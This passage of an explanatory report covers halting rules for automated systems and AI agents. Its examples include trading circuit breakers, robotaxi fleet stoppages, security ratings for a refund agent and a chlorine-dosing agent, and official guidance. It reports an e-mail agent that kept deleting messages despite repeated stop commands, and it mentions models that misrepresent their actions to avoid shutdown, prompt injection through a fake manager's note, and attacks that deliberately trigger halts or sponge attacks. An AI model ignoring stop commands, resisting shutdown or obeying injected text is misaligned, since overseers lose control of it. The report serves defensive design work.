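Under the halting rule, Knight should have disconnected the program almost immediately. The program handled about 1% of US share trading, so stopping it would have been expensive and embarrassing, but it would have cost far less than $460 million. Staff could see that the position was far above its limit without knowing the cause. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

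### Halts with a planned restart

US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in March 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index fell 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reached 13%. A 20% fall closed the market for the day. The 7% breaker tripped four times that month.

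During the pause, traders can read the news, find money and withdraw orders they regret. The exchange then collects new orders and holds an auction to set one price for each share before normal trading resumes. This planned restart reduces *K* because everyone knows roughly how long the interruption will last.

Badly chosen limits can make a halt counterproductive. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended the circuit breaker. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell after the first pause because they feared the market would close before they could.

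The refund agent's hourly limit of £2,000 could work as a circuit breaker too. On reaching it, the agent would stop for 15 minutes while staff checked the last ten payments, then restart with a limit of £50 per refund for the rest of the day. The check matters more than the pause because, while traders may change their minds during a pause, an agent that restarts with the same inputs and memory will probably repeat its mistake.

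### Stop commands that fail

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked the agent program OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten its record of the conversation and lost the instruction in the process. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots.

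The agent began deleting e-mails in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue later told the agent it had stopped only after she killed all the processes on the machine.

Yue's stop messages went through the same chat as ordinary requests. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists exact phrases that now abort a task. By default, any other message reaches a working agent only when it next consults its model, which then has to interpret the message. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post. OpenClaw had therefore probably treated at least two of Yue's three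 messages as conversation, not as stop commands.

A longer list of stop phrases helps, but someone in a panic may still use different words. Also, the documented way to stop certain background processes is to ask the agent to run a command, so stopping them still depends on the agent.

A stop control should work without the agent's cooperation, like the manual stop on a safety-instrumented system. The owner of an e-mail agent, for example, could have a phone button that cancels the agent's access to the mailbox. The agent might keep running and producing error messages, but it couldn't delete anything. This would also help with models that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown, a behaviour the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention.

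Cancelling an agent's access does not always stop everything it started. The agent may have launched other agents with their own credentials, or queued a payment that the bank will make tomorrow. The owner has to find these before an emergency, preferably by testing the stop on a working copy.

### Halts that attackers cause

If an agent is easy to stop, attackers can also take advantage of that. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) lists endless loops and unlimited planning among the ways an agent can exhaust its resources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe sponge attacks, in which an attacker deliberately gives an agent work that uses up its computing capacity or its allowance of calls to other services. Researchers have also altered images so that the models controlling robots stop issuing movements.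 A frozen robot may be dangerous if it is holding something heavy over a person, though it may be harmless beside an empty table.

An attacker can also trigger the monitor deliberately instead of manipulating the agent. Suppose the shop halts all refunds for an hour, at a cost of £150, whenever a complaint looks like a prompt injection. Eight fake complaints, sent an hour apart, would stop refunds for a working day and cost the shop £1,200. Most warnings would then be false, and staff might start bypassing the monitor, as plant operators sometimes bypass safety systems after too many needless shutdowns.

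Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. When it runs unattended, it ends the process instead. This is sensible protection against an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous, but anyone who could trick the agent into three forbidden actions in a row could stop its work.

The shop can reduce the problem by limiting what each warning stops. A suspicious complaint could go to a member of staff while the agent continues with other customers, causing a delay of a few minutes instead of an hour. Because anyone can write a suspicious complaint in a minute, the shop could reserve a complete halt for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the hourly total in the payment ledger. A stranger can raise that total only by getting the agent to pay refunds.

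## What happened when driverless taxi fleets stopped in traffic

A driverless taxi that meets something it can't interpret usually stops and asks a person for help. This is a sensible default for a single car on a quiet street, but on two evenings within about three months, dozens of taxis from a single fleet stopped in the road, first in San Francisco and then in Wuhan. In 2023, a taxi did serious harm by moving again after it had stopped.

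A car's minimal risk condition is the state it falls back to, roughly the equivalent of a safe state for a road vehicle. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard on driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under that standard, a level 4 car handles its own emergencies, while a level 3 car may need a human driver to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

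### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, spent time in the affected area. Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

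The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company saw no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending requests for confirmation much faster than usual, the answers slowed down, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

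The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Even if every stop had happened at a dark traffic signal, the cars would have crossed about three-quarters of the dark signals without a long wait. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly counts stops as cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis.

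Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this, at least for the cars that were waiting for an answer, because they were working as intended.

### Why the confirmations backed up

A company with plenty of staff can fall behind within minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 taxis are on the road and each normally requests one confirmation an hour. Twenty assistants who each answer 60 requests an hour can handle 1,200, twice what the fleet needs. If the lights then fail and every moving car sends three requests an hour, 1,800 requests arrive each hour. That is 600 more than the assistants can answer, so the queue at first grows by ten cars a minute.

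The queue doesn't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting at one junction sends no request about the next. Once 200 cars are waiting, the other 400 send 1,200 requests an hour, which is the most the assistants can answer. Each car then alternates between driving for 20 minutes and waiting for ten. At any moment a third of the fleet is standing still, although no car has malfunctioned and the assistants are working at full capacity.

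This leaves out how the stopped cars affect everyone else. A stationary taxi holds up traffic, including other taxis, which may then send their own requests for help. Smith noticed photographs of Waymo's cars blocking one another, and suspects that companies in this industry manage their queues of requests badly. If an assistant first handles the request from the car at the back of a line of taxis, that car still can't move. Starting with the car at the front, or with one that is blocking a fire station, would be better, but this requires software that treats the cars as a group.

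In the example, 30 assistants would have kept up, but on an ordinary day they would be idle two-thirds of the time. The company could instead make the cars send requests less often. If each car sent 1.5 requests an hour during the blackout, the fleet would send 900 an hour, which the original 20 assistants could handle.

Waymo's changes mostly follow this second course. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when the fleet was new and is now adapting them to the fleet's present size. Staff can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns of a sudden rise in requests, so the company can react sooner. But fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant would have told the car to wait.

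### An ambulance and a hotline

San Francisco's transport agency and its police, fire and emergency departments jointly filed the city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 reports mention blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

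Three incidents affected the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m. a Waymo car was blocking traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Shortly after 5:30 p.m. a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire.

The confirmation backlog can't have caused the incident at the substation, which happened more than two hours before the requests surged. Suspending the service didn't clear the roads, because the company still had to move the cars that were already on the street. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

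Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors in March that the surge in requests for remote help had also slowed its responses on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the same surge left cars stopped and made it harder to reach someone who could get them moved.

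Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state commission in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Although three is a small number, a 40-minute wait for an ambulance is very long. The city also thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent things to do than document them. It admits that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

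The city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, exercises with local agencies, and access to data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. At the March hearing, the company apologised for the disruption but would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

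### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026 police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, were blocking roads. Police blamed a suspected system failure and said that nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that 100 or more of the taxis were involved, Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports.

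Some cars stopped on fast roads. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, whose taxi halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour a recorded message attributed the stop to a "network issue". The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

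Lu's taxi moved off the main carriageway only after the car's emergency call system responded. The taxi could therefore still drive at that point, and might have been able to reach a safer place much earlier.

Other drivers ran into some of the stopped taxis. Wang mentions videos of rear-end collisions, and *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says there were several because the drivers behind had too little time to swerve.

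Nobody has officially explained the failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. The 凤凰网 article states as fact that a broken connection triggered a programmed stop, but names no source. In early September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go still had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Either a lost connection or a faulty instruction from a central server would explain why so many cars stopped at once.

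In response, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

The authorities finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and then resumed issuing permits in some cities (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

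Baidu's own return to Wuhan has been slower. FintecDaily says residents could book rides in three outlying districts from August, although users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local officials described the cars as doing road tests to prepare for a staged return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The two accounts are not entirely consistent, but both imply that city-wide service had not resumed.

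A draft national safety standard addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, it would require a car to respond reasonably using its own equipment when its connection becomes unstable or remote help fails.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had programmed its taxis to pull over after minor collisions rather than stay stopped in a traffic lane.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, but struck the pedestrian and stopped with the person underneath. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

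Pulling over would have been reasonable after the collision the software had inferred, since a car stopped in the road may block an ambulance or get hit from behind. But the car should not have moved at all after the collision that actually happened. A human driver who felt a bump and lost sight of a pedestrian would probably have got out to look.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It recalled the software on 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

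### Safe for one car, unsafe for a hundred

| Case | What the system treated as safe | For one car | For a hundred at once | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | Waiting for a person's confirmation | Usually safe if the answer comes quickly | Blocks junctions and emergency routes | Enough remote assistants |
| Baidu, 2026 | Apparently, stopping on the spot | Dangerous on a fast road | Also exhausts the people who could help | Probably a link to central computers |
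| Cruise, 2023 | Pulling over after a minor collision | Dangerous with a person under the car | Would usually clear the road | The car's own reading of the collision |

One stranded taxi is a familiar nuisance. Other drivers go around it until someone comes to remove it. A company's usual recovery arrangements can't cope with a hundred stranded taxis. If a company has five recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car, clearing a hundred cars takes ten hours, even if traffic doesn't delay the crews.

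A single problem can stop many driverless taxis at once because the cars in a fleet share software, servers and support staff. Human drivers also get confused at dark junctions, but they don't all stop together. In August 2023 about ten Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district, which the company blamed on mobile networks overloaded by a music festival.

Fleets are also most likely to stop when a city needs its roads most. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped taxis could get in the way after an earthquake or during a flood or fire. A company will learn little about these problems by testing its fallback with one car on a normal day.

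Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should have pulled over to the roadside. The Cruise accident suggests that a car should do so only if it has good evidence that nobody is beneath it or in its way. A car that has only lost its connection can often get this evidence from its own sensors. After a collision it may not be able to, and should stay where it is until a person has checked.

### More stoppages and more rules

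Despite Waymo's improvements, its cars contributed to another gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes cars that stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual override for public safety workers had reportedly not worked as designed. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) lists what Lurie wants, including a working override and proof that the systems can handle large incidents.

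That month, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, called on the whole industry to fix what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* mentions cars that blocked ambulances and cars that drove into emergency scenes. A rule that only told cars to stop less often would make the second problem worse. Congressman Kevin Mullin has proposed federal standards meant to prevent both.

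Waymo's cars caused traffic jams again in November when they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to pause service ahead of the next storm, a few days later, according to St. Clair (2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

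Pausing a fleet in advance is much better than stopping it in traffic, because a taxi in its depot can't block anybody. But it leaves people without a ride. Smith told ABC7 that a city can't rely on such pauses permanently, since a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. Advance pauses also work only for predictable events such as storms and festivals, not for a substation fire.

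### The case for stopping

The cars' caution has probably prevented many injuries. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The difference is large, but it was reported by the company's own researchers, such crashes are rare enough to leave the percentage uncertain, and the data end in January 2025, before Waymo expanded to its present 15 cities. Crash counts also leave out harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed, so they can't settle the argument about fleet-wide halts.

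In Wuhan a hundred or more cars stopped in evening traffic, some on fast roads, and nobody reported an injury. If the same cars had kept moving without proper control, they could easily have killed someone. But other vehicles hit some of the stopped taxis, so the lack of reported injuries was also partly due to luck and to passengers like Lu who stayed in their seats.

Driverless taxis can also create a hazard by continuing to drive. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the motor vehicle department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into such zones. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries near the site. Stopping before the closure would have kept the cars away from any road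 workers inside it, but might have exposed them to fast traffic, like the taxis in Wuhan.

Under the halting rule, a single taxi at a dark junction should nearly always wait when it is unclear whether it can proceed safely, because waiting causes a delay of a few minutes and a collision could kill someone. Stopping does more harm as the number of taxis already standing rises, and the two-hundredth may block the last open route to a hospital. That taxi's own cameras can't show how many others have stopped. Someone at the company, or software that monitors the whole fleet, has to detect the buildup and start clearing the cars off the road while most of them can still move.

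## Setting priorities for each function of an agent

No single order of confidentiality, integrity and availability suits every part of an AI agent, because the parts differ as much as a driverless taxi's brakes and its trip records. The brakes have to work every time. The company can do without the records for a day, but a leak would show where its passengers live. The alternative to a single order is to ask, for each function, how much harm the loss of each property would do.

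### Low, moderate or high

US federal agencies rate their information this way under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199. For each type of information, an agency estimates the harm from a loss of each property and chooses a level:

- Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss or a service that still works but noticeably less well.
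- Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or injuries that don't threaten anyone's life.
- High means severe or catastrophic harm, such as deaths or the loss of one of the agency's main functions.

The agency writes the result, called a security category (SC), in a fixed form:

SC = {(confidentiality, *level*), (integrity, *level*), (availability, *level*)}

In one of NIST's examples, the public information on a web server has no confidentiality rating and is rated moderate for integrity and availability. In another, a law enforcement agency's investigative files are rated high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. So the order of priority depends on the type of information. But most systems hold several types, and for each property, FIPS 199 gives the whole system the highest level of any type it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark.

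NIST also gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system's sensor data has no confidentiality rating but is rated high for integrity and availability, and its routine administrative information is rated low for all three. Taking the highest rating for each property, the high water mark, gives the system low confidentiality, high integrity and high availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of information about the system itself could do more harm than the first ratings suggest.

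Confidentiality comes last in this example, as in the industrial ordering, but integrity and availability rank equally. FIPS 199 therefore doesn't help operators decide whether to stop or keep running on a doubtful reading. It covers only harm, so an agency must also consider threats and weaknesses to estimate the risk.

FIPS 199 leaves another gap for AI agents because it rates information and not the programs that process it. It says in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings, but it omits these for simplicity, on the assumption that the information ratings cover the worst case. That may be adequate for a filing system, but an agent does much of its harm by acting, so its planning, actions and stop control need ratings even when the information in them has a low rating.

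Another footnote requires password files and cryptographic keys to have the same protection as the most sensitive user information on the system. An agent's credentials should be protected the same way.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

The 62443 series has a method of its own for dividing up an industrial system. ISA (2020) begins the part on risk assessment by admitting that there is "no simple recipe" for securing one, because every system presents different risks and every owner tolerates a different amount of risk. A plant then follows these steps:

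1. It defines the system it is going to assess.
2. It divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment that belongs together because of its risk, as IEC explains, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has common security requirements.
3. It assesses the risk of each zone and conduit.
4. It sets a target security level for each.
5. It documents the security requirements.

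Security levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 0 sets no requirement. Level 1 covers accidental or casual violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers who understand control systems, and level 4 covers such attackers with extensive resources.

A zone can have a different level for each of the seven groups of requirements in the series. For example, it might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality. The groups listed in Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025) include identifying users and devices and controlling what they may do.

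LMU's lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), distinguish the target security level from the level a component can reach and the level the plant has achieved. If the achieved level is below the target, the operator has to upgrade the equipment or compensate in another way.

The waterworks could put the pump, its ordinary controller, the chlorine alarm and the operators' override in one zone, the dosing agent in another, and the supplier's computers in a third. The conduit from the agent to the pump would carry only the new set point, and a conventional program at the pump's end would reject any value outside the operators' limits. An attacker who took over the agent could then send bad set points within the limits but couldn't switch off the alarm.

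ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance, notes that the standards have spread from process plants to building automation, medical devices and transport. An online shop belongs to none of these fields, but it can use the same division into zones. Its contact form, which anyone can write to, would be one zone and its payment system another. The conduit from the refund agent to the payment system would carry only an order number and an amount.

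FIPS 199 levels complement security levels because the former measure the harm a breach could do and the latter measure the capability of the attacker a system must resist. Both the waterworks' dose limits and the shop's £200 ceiling need a high integrity rating, since changing either could do severe damage. But the shop mostly faces opportunists and fraudsters, while the waterworks may also face a foreign state, so it would choose a higher security level for the same rating.

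### Ratings for the two agents

The table applies the three FIPS 199 levels to the parts of the agent pipeline, including planning and the other running programs. It adds a row for the credential store, which holds the passwords and tokens the agent needs to act. Each cell gives the levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order.

The ratings assume that the other parts of the pipeline work, that an ordinary controller or an operator can take over the dosing, and that staff can handle refunds by hand. For the waterworks, "High" means possible deaths, and for the shop it means a loss that could threaten the business.

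| Function | Dosing agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing or reading | Low, high, moderate | High, moderate, low |
| Memory | Moderate, moderate, low | Moderate, moderate, low |
| Planning | Low, moderate, low | Low, moderate, low |
| Permission checks | Low, high, low | Low, high, low |
| Action | Low, high, low | Low, high, low |
| Stop control | Low, high, high | Low, high, high |
| Logs | Moderate, moderate, low | Moderate, moderate, low |
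| Credential store | High, moderate, low | High, moderate, low |

The two agents differ most in the top row. A false chlorine reading can mislead both the agent and the alarm for weeks, so integrity comes first for the dosing agent. The refund agent can open every customer's order, so a leak is the worst outcome. If the shop let the agent open only the order a complaint is about, a leak would expose only one customer, and the confidentiality rating could drop to low.

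Planning needs less integrity than sensing at the waterworks. If someone manipulates the agent's planning but the meter still reads correctly, the chlorine alarm soon sounds and an operator takes over. Action needs more integrity than planning, because an attacker who alters a command after the permission check can bypass the limits. This is a good reason to put the check as close to the pump or the payment system as possible.

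The permission checks get a low availability rating only if they block every command when they fail. The agent then cannot act, and people or simpler automation do its work. Checks that let commands through when they failed would need a high rating, because a failure would remove the limits on the agent.

The stop control needs both availability and integrity. If it fails while the refund agent is approving every claim, the shop could lose £200 on each of a thousand claims a day. Someone who can tamper with the stop control can disable it just when the shop needs it, or keep halting the agent for no reason. For the credential store, confidentiality matters most. If the store fails, the agent stops and someone else does the job, but a stranger with a copied credential can act as the agent.

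The high water mark would hide these differences, because it gives the whole agent its highest rating for each property. The dosing agent would be rated high for confidentiality, because of the credential store, and also high for integrity and availability. The refund agent would get the same three ratings, although a leak of customers' orders is the shop's main worry and barely concerns the waterworks.

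### If nobody can take over the dosing

These ratings depend on the fallback. Suppose the waterworks has removed the ordinary controller's dosing mode, and the last operator who could set the dose by hand has retired. If the agent stops, the pump keeps its last setting, which is too low once morning demand begins.

Six of the dosing agent's ratings then rise:

| Function | Property | With a fallback | Without one |
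|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Availability | Moderate | High |
| Planning | Integrity | Moderate | High |
| Planning | Availability | Low | High |
| Permission checks | Availability | Low | High |
| Action | Availability | Low | High |
| Credential store | Availability | Low | High |

Planning needs a higher integrity rating because nobody who can correct the dose responds to the alarm anymore. The other changes all concern availability. A crashed permission check used to be a nuisance, but now it leaves the town with a fixed dose. The ratings for memory and logs stay the same because the agent can choose a dose without either.

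The stop control's ratings don't change, but using it becomes dangerous. Operators still need a way to halt a manipulated agent, but halting it now leaves nothing to adjust the chlorine in the water. Restoring the old dosing mode would almost certainly cost less than making five parts of the agent extremely reliable, and it would make the stop control safe to use again.

### What the official guidance asks for

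CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies published in December 2025, recommends this kind of fallback and advises plants to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved.

The guidance is stricter about safety. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false answers. CISA expects most AI near the equipment to be predictive models, with language models used mainly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The warning about language models wouldn't apply to a dosing agent that learned from flow and chlorine figures alone, but the agent would still face the broader concern in the same passage that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently.

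The guidance comes close to rating functions separately in a hypothetical case where a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company must protect the collected data in storage and in transit, log every access or change, and limit data collection to less than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must also be rare. The data needs confidentiality and integrity, while the bandwidth limit keeps the network available to other equipment.

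The guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May was written for office systems. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. They also recommend "graceful degradation", so that agents keep some of their functions when others fail.

These recommendations are compatible when uncertainty and failure occur separately. An agent that can't tell whether a claim is genuine should stop, and one whose translation tool has crashed can keep processing claims in English. But the recommendations conflict when a failure causes the uncertainty. If the refund agent loses its connection to the order records, for example, it could keep paying small claims based on customers' own receipts, or it could send every claim to staff. The guidance supports both options but doesn't cover how to choose between them.

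Its conclusion partly answers this by putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the shop this probably means stopping, because partial service would mainly save staff time. At a waterworks without a fallback, these priorities conflict, because resilience requires continued dosing while containment requires a halt. The guidance mostly avoids such cases by restricting agents to low-risk tasks, though its introduction acknowledges that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence.

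The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. But an agent that refers cases whenever it is uncertain makes part of that decision itself. A manipulated agent may not be uncertain at all, like the refund agent that read a fake manager's note. The owner can reduce this problem by defining uncertainty as conditions that a conventional program can check, such as a missing order record or two chlorine meters whose readings differ by more than 10%.

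Another recommendation is to verify an agent's identity and authority at a central point for every request. If that point fails, the agent can do nothing. Stopping suits the refund agent, but 62443 requires a plant's essential functions to continue when an identity server fails. The waterworks can follow both the recommendation and the standard by applying the central check to the agent and keeping the pump's own controller independent of that check.

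The two sets of guidance are compatible when a fallback exists. The agent stops in case of doubt, as the 2026 text recommends, and the ordinary controller keeps the plant running, as the 2025 text requires. Without a fallback, the operator must disregard one or the other. CISA would presumably reply that the waterworks should have kept its old controller, which is sound advice but doesn't help the operator on duty once that controller is gone. The 2025 guidance is also voluntary, so a plant can still end up without a fallback.

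CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust in industrial plants settles one conflict. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even from inside the network, and a strict version could lock out an operator during an emergency. The guide's break-glass (emergency access) accounts put availability first until the emergency ends. This rule can be definite because it covers one function, whereas "stop when uncertain" has to cover everything an agent might do.

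### European law and Microsoft's draft code

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the agencies' guidance. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can intervene or press a stop button that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, which a provider may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It also requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour or extract confidential information.

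The Act doesn't rank these requirements. Article 14 also presupposes that a safe state exists, which is doubtful for a dosing agent without a fallback. Since Article 15 mentions both backup and fail-safe plans, a provider could comply with a design that either keeps running or stops. The choice depends on the system's purpose and risks, so someone still has to make the judgements in the table.

The dosing agent would probably count as high-risk because the Act's list includes safety components in the water supply, but the refund agent probably wouldn't. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

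Microsoft AI has proposed something closer to a fixed order in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft that covers the company's own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

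Microsoft's rules for its AI models take priority over users' preferences and particular tasks (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). Models must not use deception, collusion or similar means to stop authorised people or systems from directing them, changing them or switching them off. They also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

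This order ranks functions rather than security properties, with the stop control above the action. The answer is clear for the refund agent, which should accept a halt even with claims in the queue. The waterworks agent must also accept a halt, but the plant still has to decide whether anyone should order one and what will adjust the chlorine afterwards.

The word "authorised" also matters, because a model that obeys every stop command would obey an attacker's too. The code therefore depends on the integrity of the stop control. A code of conduct governs only how a model should behave, so it can't replace an independent stop control like the one Summer Yue needed.

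### Cost, guesswork and ties

Rating every function is a lot of work. An agent with eight functions needs 24 ratings, one per function for each of the three properties, so a company with 50 such agents would need 1,200. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours of meetings, and any new tool or permission could make some ratings obsolete. A company can save much of this time by rating similar agents together and giving one quick rating to an agent that only drafts internal memos. It should spend the effort on agents that can do something irreversible.

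The ratings are also subjective. FIPS 199 doesn't put a figure on a "significant" or a "major" financial loss. In the table, the dosing agent's memory has a moderate rating for confidentiality because a record of doses and readings could help an attacker plan a hidden attack. An engineer who thinks such attacks are far-fetched would rate it low, and no measurement would prove either rating right.

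Ties are a more serious problem. In the first table, memory, stop control and logs each have two properties tied for the highest rating, for both agents. Without a fallback, all eight of the dosing agent's functions have such a tie. The method therefore helps least in the plant where setting priorities matters most, because its three levels are too coarse to show which of two disastrous failures is worse.

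The owner can sometimes break a tie between two properties by dividing the function. Availability comes first for stopping the refund agent, because any member of staff should be able to do that without a password. Restarting it can wait until a manager logs in and confirms that the fault is gone, so integrity comes first there.

Reversibility can settle others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to consider it when they classify an agent's actions. The shop can replace an altered log if it keeps a protected copy, but it can't take back a leaked one. That favours confidentiality, so the shop might record order numbers in the logs instead of customers' names. Where neither approach works, the owner has to estimate the probabilities and costs in the halting rule, however roughly.

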